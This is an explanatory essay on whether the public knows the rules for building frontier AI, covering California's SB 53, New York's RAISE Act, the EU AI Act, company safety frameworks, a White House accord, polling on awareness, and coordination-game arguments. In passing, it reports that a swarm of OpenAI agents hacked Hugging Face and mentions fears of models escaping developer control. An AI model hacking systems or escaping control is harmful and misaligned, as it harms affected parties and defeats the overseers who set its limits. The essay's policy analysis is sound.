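# Should the Public Know the Rules for Building Advanced AI? The Case, the Obstacles and the Precedents

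## What are the rules for building advanced AI, and who can read them?

An AI model is a program that a developer builds through training, in which computers adjust a very large number of internal values, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of text, images or other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, usually trained with a great deal of computing power. Only a few companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These models write software, answer scientific questions and operate other computer systems. Legislators in several places fear that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control.

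A development rule is any requirement on how companies train, test, secure or release advanced AI models. Some of these rules are laws, and a company that breaks one can be taken to court. Others are part of a company safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes this document and can change it. A voluntary accord is a common promise that several parties sign but no court will enforce. A norm is less formal still. It is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not anyone has written it down.

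Publishing safety frameworks was voluntary at first, but California now requires it by law. By the middle of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had each adopted a framework. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) pointed out that these disclosures were voluntary and that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing them as models became more powerful. Under Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, companies would post their frameworks online. They could redact trade secrets and anything dangerous to public safety, but would have to briefly justify each omission. Less than three months later, California enacted a law with much the same design.

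### The American state laws

That law is the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later retraining. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a safety framework, post it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and comply with it. The document has to describe, among other things:

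- how the company decides that a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and which safeguards then follow;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft;
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

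SB 53 makes each company's own promises enforceable rather than setting a level of safety that models must meet. A large developer that departs from its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that no California rule sets a substantive standard for a frontier model to meet before release. So a citizen who wants to know what SB 53 requires of OpenAI must read both the statute and OpenAI's framework.

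The public cannot see everything that companies write to comply with the law. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. They report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents.

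California has since added two laws, both from September 2026, that regulate the people who audit AI systems. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November the state recommended further legislation, including safety and security standards, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. These proposals are not yet binding.

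New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, closely follows the Californian model. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers, by the same $500 million test, must publish a framework and comply with it, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The last round of amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York is stricter in some respects. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI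 Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which predates the final amendment, describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a yearly public report from the new office.

Illinois has joined California and New York with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three state laws together as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It is uncertain how long they will survive, because the federal government has set out to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the California and New York laws among the possible targets.

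### The European Union

One chapter of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers "general-purpose" models, which include frontier models. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

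The Act describes risk in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a safety framework and a report on each model, and sends both to the AI Office.

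Europe's publication rules are less demanding than California's. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and the RAISE Act will do so from January. The AI Act has no such requirement. It requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and the Code asks signatories to publish a summarised framework only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europeans can still read the full frameworks, which the companies post online, partly to comply with Californian law.

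### What the companies have written

Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three share a basic plan. The company names certain dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level. The companies use different names for the levels and attach different promises to them.

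Companies also change their promises. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Someone who knew only the 2025 policy would then have been wrong about an important part of it. SB 53 allows such changes, but the company has to publish them and give its reasons.

### The White House accord

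At federal level there is no comparable statute. There is an accord, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Trump posted the text on his social network, Truth Social, the same evening, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

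1. internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to prevent hacking;
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, and none of the four layers gives the public a way to see the auditors' findings.

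The accord has since become somewhat more definite. On 3 December officials met the signatories and the White House announced deadlines, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review compliance. Binding rules may follow. MeriTalk (2026) reports that a federal task force, created on 4 October with 120 days to make recommendations, is considering mandatory incident reporting.

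The table shows where each rule stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it bind? | Is the text public? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content; for models with systemic risk also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Yes | Yes | The Commission's AI Office |
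| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the AI Office | No, but following it helps to show compliance with the Act | Yes; company frameworks in summary, and only where necessary | The AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk summaries at release; report incidents | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, and large developers must publish their frameworks | The Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
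| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, and large developers must publish their frameworks | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General seeks penalties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting | Yes, as state law | Yes | State authorities |
| Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Test for dangerous capabilities; strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a set level | Not by themselves; SB 53 makes large developers keep to them | Yes, with possible redactions | The company; in California also the Attorney General |
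| White House accord | Internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | No | Yes | Auditors whom the company hires, and its own board |

### Four levels of being informed

As the fourth column shows, anyone with an internet connection can read every rule in the table. AGORA, a research collection of AI laws, also has a plain-text copy of SB 53. This doesn't necessarily mean the public is informed, because "informed" can mean at least four things. The example of a speed limit shows how much they differ.

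Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on one street to 30 kilometres an hour. *Availability* means that people can read the order, which is kept in a register at the town hall. *Awareness* means that drivers know the street has a new limit. *Comprehension* means that they understand what it requires, such as keeping to 30 at all hours and not only when the school is open. *Common knowledge* means that each driver also knows that the others know. A cyclist can then pull out expecting cars to be slow, and a driver who keeps to 30 need not worry that the driver behind expects 50. A road sign achieves most of this at once, because everyone who passes it can see that everyone else passes it too, but the rules for developing AI have no equivalent.

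Whether the public should be informed about AI rules is a separate question at each level, and a person can answer yes at one level and no at the next without contradiction. At the level of availability, the dispute is about secrecy. That dispute is largely settled for the rules in the table, but continues over related material: redacted passages, incident reports, auditors' findings, and a federal framework for reviewing new models. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House declined to publish the framework in August 2026.

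California's legislators wrote in their findings that public trust would benefit from access to information about frontier AI and from "increased awareness" of its capabilities. They then required developers to post documents on a website. This gives the public access, but awareness still depends on journalists drawing attention to the documents or people finding them by chance.

Someone who wants every framework published may still doubt that millions of people should spend an evening learning what the frameworks require, when a few hundred specialists could read them on everyone's behalf. Even people who read for a living can easily misunderstand them. Duball's report, written for an association of privacy professionals, describes the accord's promise on hacking as a commitment that models will not access technical systems in "intended ways", but the word in the accord is "unintended".

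Common knowledge matters when people act on what they expect others to do. A customer who leaves a company for breaking its own framework has little effect alone, but she has more if she can count on other customers to recognise the breach and leave too. Even if many of them have read the framework privately, she needs some public sign that they understood the rule before she can count on them.

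## How much does the public know about these rules now?

Most Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but pollsters rarely ask whether they know which rules already exist. News reports often treat people who worry about AI or want it regulated as if they also knew the rules.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on an October poll, quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complaining about President Trump's approach to AI companies: "we're not going to regulate them." She clearly wants rules, and her complaint is close to the truth about federal law. But neither her complaint nor a poll that counted her among those who want more regulation would show whether she has heard of California's SB 53.

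### Worry and the wish for regulation

Several organisations polled Americans in the autumn of 2026, a few months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed questions about safety rules. Pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The interviews ended two days before the White House accord, so they don't capture reactions to it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults by the polling firm YouGov from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The poll that the Associated Press runs with the research centre NORC followed in October, as did Navigator Research's *More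 Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

An earlier source, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, allows a comparison over time. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

| Poll | What it asked | Answers | What this measures |
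|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all | Worry |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune, October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly | Worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Wish for regulation |
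| CBS News and YouGov, September | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Most want it slower, very few want it stopped | Wish for restraint |
| Navigator Research, October | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less | Wish for regulation |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring and summer | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little: 65%, then 68% | Wish for regulation |
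| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring and summer | How much have you heard, read or seen about AI? | At least a moderate amount: 78%, then 76% | Attention to AI |

Navigator found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans want more regulation of AI. But AI does not yet rank high among people's concerns. When asked which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI, three times the share in December 2025, while 61% included inflation and the cost of living. Most people therefore have no pressing reason to look up what the rules require.

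Nothing in the table tests whether people know a rule. The Annenberg question about what people have heard comes closest, but a person can hear a lot about AI through chatbots, layoffs and data centres without hearing of any law. The 78% supports only the claim that people have heard of AI, although The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, a report on the spring survey, concluded that companies face a public that is "informed, skeptical, and asking tougher questions".

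### How many people have heard of a rule?

The broadest evidence comes from a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The full results are in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Of the respondents, 83% were not aware of any laws, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Norway had the highest figure among the advanced economies, at 32%, and most of the others were below 17%.

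These figures are nearly two years old. The interviews took place before February 2025, when the first duties under the EU's AI Act began to apply, and before California, New York or Illinois had passed their current laws. The researchers found no difference in awareness between countries under the AI Act and other advanced economies, and attributed this to the timing. Awareness has probably risen since, but no repeat survey has measured by how much.

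The question also relies on people's own reports of whether they are aware of a rule, which nobody checks. More recent fieldwork would not fix this. A Chinese respondent who answered yes may have been thinking of a data protection law. Someone who answered no may have been well informed if their country had hardly any AI rules.

A question about a named law is a firmer test of what people know. The polling firm Forsa asked 1,001 Germans, "Have you ever heard of the European AI regulation (EU AI Act)?" in a survey for the TÜV Association, a body of technical inspection companies. Seventy-two percent had not, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*, which quotes the question. In the same survey, 68% had little or no confidence that government policy in Germany and Europe would limit the harms of AI through laws and regulations. If everyone answered both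 questions, at least 40% distrusted the policy without having heard of the main law that carries it out.

Public awareness is also low for rules outside AI. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, affects nearly everyone who uses social media. Pollsters in several EU countries told people what the act does before asking whether they had heard of it, which makes it easy to say yes. Even so, the highest share who said yes was 28%, in Hungary, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. A sociologist on the project attributed Hungary's lead to a public row over how the government there was applying the law. On that reading, the political dispute did more to make people aware of the act than its publication alone had done.

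Other large surveys have asked about related topics. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, asked 3,513 UK residents which uses of AI they knew. 93% had heard of driverless cars and 18% had heard of AI in welfare assessments, according to NatCen, a social research institute. Asked about rules, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022 (Say, 2025). The European Commission's Eurobarometer of February and March 2026 found that 51% of respondents thought their digital rights were well protected, up from 44%, as reported in HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026). This result measures confidence, which people can have in a law they know nothing about.

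### Why support for more regulation shows little about understanding

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but that figure doesn't separate people who know the current rules from people who don't. Someone who had read SB 53 closely might support the proposal because that law sets no standard for the models, and someone who had never heard of SB 53 could give the same answer because independent safety standards sound sensible.

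Many people also give an opinion on rules they have never heard of. The Melbourne researchers asked respondents whether they agreed with four statements about existing safeguards, such as "The current law helps ensure the use of AI (specific application) is safe". On average, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, so about four in five took a side, although fewer than one in five were aware of any rule. In the Czech Republic, where 5% were aware of any, 36% agreed and 39% disagreed.

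Some of those who disagreed had a sound reason, because a person who knows of no law may fairly doubt that the law protects her. The Czechs who agreed were probably expressing a general trust in AI. Across the whole survey, people's answers about safeguards were closely correlated with their trust in AI systems (0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The Annenberg figures show the same pattern. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 47% had heard little or nothing about it by the summer. Only 2% of this group were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about right, and 71% chose "too little". Americans do admit doubt on other questions, though. When the same centre asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, 33% were not sure.

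People may be more likely to say they are unsure when the pollster makes it easy. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll of October, the three substantive answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no one unsure. The share who thought AI was advancing too fast was nearly the same, at 64%, but the other two answers together had grown from 21% to 35%. Opinion may have changed in those eight months, but it is at least as likely that people who would have told Pew they weren't sure gave AP-NORC one of the three answers.

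People also tend to agree with proposals presented one at a time. In the Melbourne survey, between 64% and 76% of respondents supported each of five possible arrangements for regulating AI. Regulation by the industry itself got 65% and a dedicated independent regulator 64%, so at least 29% must have supported both. When Navigator asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 21% picked AI companies. The surveys also differed in population and subject, since one was about who should regulate AI and the other about whom people trust to do it. But much of the support for industry regulation seems to depend on respondents not having to choose between options.

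Question wording can change the result even when two polls are only a week apart. In mid-September, CBS News found that very few Americans thought AI "should be stopped completely". A week later, Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while another 47% chose to slow down. Support for stopping was higher in the Quinnipiac poll because its option was a pause for certain systems, with a condition for ending it, whereas the CBS wording sounds permanent and covers all AI. Respondents may have understood both questions very well, but neither figure alone shows how many Americans want AI stopped.

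In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn that simple changes in terminology can produce vastly different survey responses. But their article also contains evidence that public support for regulation is not just a product of wording. In an international survey in October 2022, 71% disagreed with the statement that "AI regulation is not needed". In the Melbourne survey two years later, 70% agreed that regulation was needed. If people simply agreed with any statement they were given, the first figure should have been far lower.

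Politicians can take the majority's support for regulation seriously as a preference. A voter can conclude from the attack on Hugging Face that the existing safeguards failed without knowing the text of SB 53, but she would need to know more to judge whether the remedy is a new law, better enforcement of an old one, or a change to a company's framework.

### What a test of comprehension would ask

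Hardly any surveys test whether people understand AI rules, and none of the findings above shows how many people could state what one requires. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Its summary reports how aware people are of AI and how much they support governing it, but not whether they know the rules. The database also ends before the EU and California passed their rules.

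Writing such a test would not be hard. It could include questions like these, each with "don't know" as an option:

- Does California set a level of safety that a frontier model must reach before release? (No.)
- May a company change its safety framework after publishing it? (Yes, but a large developer must publish a material change and its reasons.)
- Can a court enforce the White House accord? (No.)
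- Does SB 53 let the public read companies' reports of safety incidents? (No.)

Few people would probably score well on questions about these rules. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the respondents in the Melbourne survey did not feel that they understood AI itself. The kinds of mistake people made would matter more than the average score. People who wrongly believe that an official approves every model before release might not object when a company skips a test. People who believe that no rules exist might campaign for a duty to publish safety frameworks, which California already imposes. Without such questions, a legislator who reads that 66% want more regulation cannot tell how many of them want something that is already law.

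There is even less evidence on common knowledge, because measuring it would require asking people what they think *other* people know. Dreksler and colleagues point out that climate researchers have compared how many people support climate action with how many are believed to support it. A pollster could do something similar for AI rules by asking respondents whether they know that large developers must follow their own frameworks, and then what share of the country they think knows it. The second answer bears on whether a customer who leaves a company over a broken promise expects others to do the same.

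## How could wide public understanding make the rules work better?

Wide public knowledge of the AI rules could change what companies and governments do in at least four ways. People who know a rule can notice when a company breaks it. A developer may be more willing to follow a rule if it can count on its rivals to follow it too. Voters and pressure groups can punish a government politically for breaking a treaty. Some people also hold that nobody should build the most powerful systems until the public agrees, and the public can hardly agree to something it doesn't understand.

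### Noticing when a company breaks a rule

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself, for example by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to report violations, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress, and that a legislature that waits for complaints is not necessarily neglecting its duty to supervise.

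SB 53 creates no inspectorate to look inside frontier AI companies, so California's Attorney General will often learn of a breach only if someone reports it. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons before employees start using it, and a team in a hurry skips the test. For the state to enforce that promise, an engineer has to notice that nobody ran the test. She also has to know that the framework required it, or she won't recognize the omission as a breach. Then she has to tell the Attorney General, or a journalist whose story the Attorney General will read, and the office has to investigate and sue.

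A breach can be much more likely to be reported if the engineers who could spot it know the rule. Suppose ten engineers can see that a required test is missing, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it if she knows it is a breach. If each has a 10% chance of knowing the rule, the chance that at least one reports is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). If all ten know it, the chance is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). This assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic, since colleagues who all recognise a breach may each wait for someone else to speak. Teaching the rule to people outside the company wouldn't raise the chance of a report in this case, because they can't see that the test is missing.

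Anyone outside the company can detect other breaches, such as a large developer failing to publish a risk summary with its new model or to give reasons for a change to its framework within 30 days. Only one person needs to notice the breach, provided that a journalist or an official listens to them.

This kind of oversight fails when the people who would recognise a breach cannot see it, for example because passages are redacted or incident reports are confidential. It also fails when people misunderstand the rules. Someone who believes an official has to approve every model will complain about legal releases, and officials who receive many such complaints may start to ignore them.

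Even a correct complaint has to persuade officials who know less about the model than the company does. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes how scholars long disagreed about the same problem in government. Some assumed that bureaucrats would use their expertise to mislead legislators, so delegating power to them meant giving it up. Others assumed that oversight would prevent this. For frontier AI, the outcome of a complaint probably depends on whether the Attorney General can consult experts who don't work for the company.

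### Trusting other developers to comply

A developer may follow a burdensome rule only if it expects its competitors to follow it too. The philosopher David Lewis analysed situations like this in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he was interested in social conventions, regularities in behaviour that people keep to because they expect others to do the same. Lewis found the basic idea in David Hume, who described several people in a rowing boat, each wanting to row at the same rate as the others. Hume thought people could coordinate only if they knew what behaviour to expect from one another, according to the encyclopedia's *Common Knowledge*.

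The political scientist Michael Chwe applied this idea to ceremonies, advertising and protest in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He defines a coordination problem as a situation in which each person wants to take part in a joint action only if others do. Economists also call this an assurance game.

Imagine two developers that must each decide whether to follow a demanding testing rule, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both comply, customers trust the whole industry and each developer gets 4. A developer that complies alone gets 0, because it bears the cost and delay while its rival takes its customers. A developer that does not comply gets 3 whatever the other does.

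| One developer's choice | Payoff if the other complies | Payoff if the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 0 |
| Do not comply | 3 | 3 |
| Do not comply, with a 30% chance of detection and a penalty of 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Let *p* be one developer's estimate of the chance that the other will comply. Complying is then worth 4*p* on average and not complying is worth 3, so complying is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 0.75. A developer that is 70% sure its rival will comply will therefore break the rule, even though both would like to keep it.

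With a 30% chance of detection and a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which reduces the value of breaking the rule from 3 to 1.5. Complying is then the better choice if 4*p* is greater than 1.5, so the threshold for *p* falls to 0.375. If the chance of detection rose to 60%, the expected penalty would be 3, breaking the rule would be worth nothing, and even the slightest confidence in the other developer would be enough to make complying the better choice. The engineers who report missing tests therefore deter their own employer from breaking the rule and also give its rivals a reason to expect it to comply.

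A developer needs more than a copy of the rule to reach this confidence. Suppose both developers have read the rule and each would comply if it were sure the other would. Developer A knows that B has read it, but thinks there is a 40% chance that B doubts A's intentions and will therefore break the rule, so *p* is 0.6 for A. That is below the bar without penalties, so A breaks the rule, but above the bar with the 30% chance of detection, so A complies.

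According to Chwe, people solve such problems with public events, because everyone who attends can see that the others are paying attention too. The signing of the White House accord worked this way for the six companies. Each knows that the other five signed and that they know it signed, so the promises are common knowledge among them, although the companies' intention to keep those promises is not.

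Some field evidence suggests that common knowledge has an effect of its own. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes a study by Eric Arias of an audio soap opera against violence towards women, played in a rural community in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. The programme had no significant effect on people's attitudes when they listened at home on a CD player, but it did when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. In public, each listener knew that others were hearing it too. The study covered only one village. It also measured attitudes, so it is better evidence of how customers might react to a broken promise than of how companies would behave.

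Footbinding lasted over a thousand years in China. Chwe draws on the political scientist Gerry Mackie, who argued that families kept binding their daughters' feet because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry while everyone else followed the custom. The practice collapsed within a generation after reformers founded societies whose members pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

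Governments can also prevent common knowledge without keeping anything secret. In 1977 President Sadat of Egypt tried to raise the long-fixed price of bread, and major riots followed. Afterwards the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. As Chwe points out, each person could notice the change in her own loaf but couldn't tell how many others had noticed. A company that weakens its safety framework a sentence at a time could benefit in the same way, even if it publishes every version as SB 53 requires.

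One objection is that nobody reasons through endless layers of "I know that you know that I know", and a large society could hardly ever complete them. People often coordinate without them. Drivers keep to the right because they have seen other drivers do it. Similarly, a few years of visible compliance might reassure developers more than any ceremony. There are also only a few frontier developers, so they could build this confidence among themselves without the public knowing.

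### When a developer gains by cheating

Developers may not fit the assurance game, which assumes that each would rather comply if its rival does. Suppose each developer gets 3 if both comply, but one that cheats while the other complies gets 5 because it releases a stronger model months earlier. Then a developer gains 2 by cheating even if it is certain that its rival will comply. Chwe stresses that this situation, a free-rider problem or prisoners' dilemma, differs from a coordination problem. People can solve a coordination problem by communicating, but a free-rider problem persists until something changes their incentives.

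Mutual compliance holds only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 2. With the earlier figures, the product is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the developer still gets 3.5 from cheating and only 3 from complying. To change that, the chance of detection would have to rise above 40% with the same penalty, or the penalty would have to rise above about 6.7 with the same chance of detection. If neither number changed, the developer would still cheat even if everyone in the country knew the rule.

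Fines under current law are small for large AI developers. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face its heavier duties. The EU's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover are closer to what a company could gain by breaking the rules. The rest of the penalty would have to come from losing customers, investors and employees.

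Punishing a company is itself a coordination problem. Chwe observes that a person usually wants to join in a sanction only if others do. A customer who leaves a company by herself, for example, has little effect. Common knowledge of the rule among customers could therefore raise the penalty for breaking it, even in a prisoners' dilemma, although it would not remove the temptation to cheat.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoners' dilemma. Anthropic, which dropped its pledge to pause development, might have kept it if it had trusted its rivals to do the same, or it might have gone ahead in any case. Publicity about everyone's commitments could restore such pledges in an assurance game, but in a prisoners' dilemma it would have little effect without inspection and larger penalties.

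### Making it costly for a government to break a treaty

Governments that agreed to limit frontier AI would also be tempted to cheat, and no Attorney General could sue them. Pressure from their own citizens might hold them to the agreement instead.

An audience cost is the political penalty a leader faces at home for openly breaking a commitment. The political scientist James Fearon set out the idea in 1994 in a theory of international crises. In Chaudoin's summary (*Promises or Policies?*, 2012), a leader who backs down lets opponents at home accuse him of damaging the country's "credibility, face or honor". A leader who expects this will hesitate to break his word, so foreign governments have more reason to believe him. Later scholars extended the argument from threats to treaties. It holds only if the leader commits publicly and voters learn that he broke the commitment and hold it against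 him.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested the argument with survey experiments. Respondents read about a foreign country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president threatened military action to prevent the invasion but did nothing when it happened. In the other, the president stayed out from the start. Respondents who read about the empty threat were about 16% more likely to disapprove of the president. A similar 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a difference of about 22%.

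Chaudoin uses two imaginary voters to explain a weakness in these experiments. A hawk who wanted military action may disapprove of the president who backed down, and a dove who dislikes threats may disapprove of him for making one. Both would add to the measured audience cost even if neither cared whether the president kept his word.

An invasion is also very different from a treaty on training AI models. Another experiment by Tomz, from 2008, tested a closer case, an embargo on imports from Burma. Respondents who read that the embargo would violate international law were 17% more likely to oppose it. This suggests that knowing about a legal obligation can change people's opinion of a policy.

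It is less clear why voters object. Fearon argues that they care about their country's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the world politics blog *Duck of Minerva*, reported a test of this. Some American respondents read about a US president who backed down from a threat, and others read about a foreign leader who did the same. If they were defending their country's reputation, they should have disapproved only of the US president. They disapproved of both, so people may simply dislike leaders who back down.

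Chaudoin's main objection is that voters may care much more about the policy than about the promise. A worker whose job depends on a tariff is unlikely to want it lowered merely because it violates a trade agreement. In an experiment published in 2014, Chaudoin described a politician deciding whether to impose trade barriers and gave respondents arguments for and against. Some respondents read that the barriers would break an international agreement, while others read a different argument against them. He also asked respondents for their general views on trade policy.

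In the sample as a whole, approval fell significantly when respondents learned of the broken agreement. But the effect came from people with no opinion on trade. Those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted much less. In a follow-up survey, the prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law had stronger effects than inconsistency.

Kenya provides an example from outside the laboratory. It joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later pursued six politicians over the violence that followed the 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll, 82% of respondents in the Nyanza region were happy about this, but only 44% of those in the Central region were. Chaudoin attributes the gap to support for the accused politicians, since the whole country had made the same commitment to the court.

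These findings are mixed news for supporters of an AI treaty. Most Americans want more regulation, so many would object if a president let companies train a model that a treaty prohibited. But they would be objecting to the lax policy, and the broken promise might add little. Voters in a region whose economy depended on data centres might welcome the breach. The promise would probably affect opinion most on technical points on which few people have a view, such as how much computing power a company may use before it must notify an inspector. Yet these are also the points that newspapers are least likely to explain.

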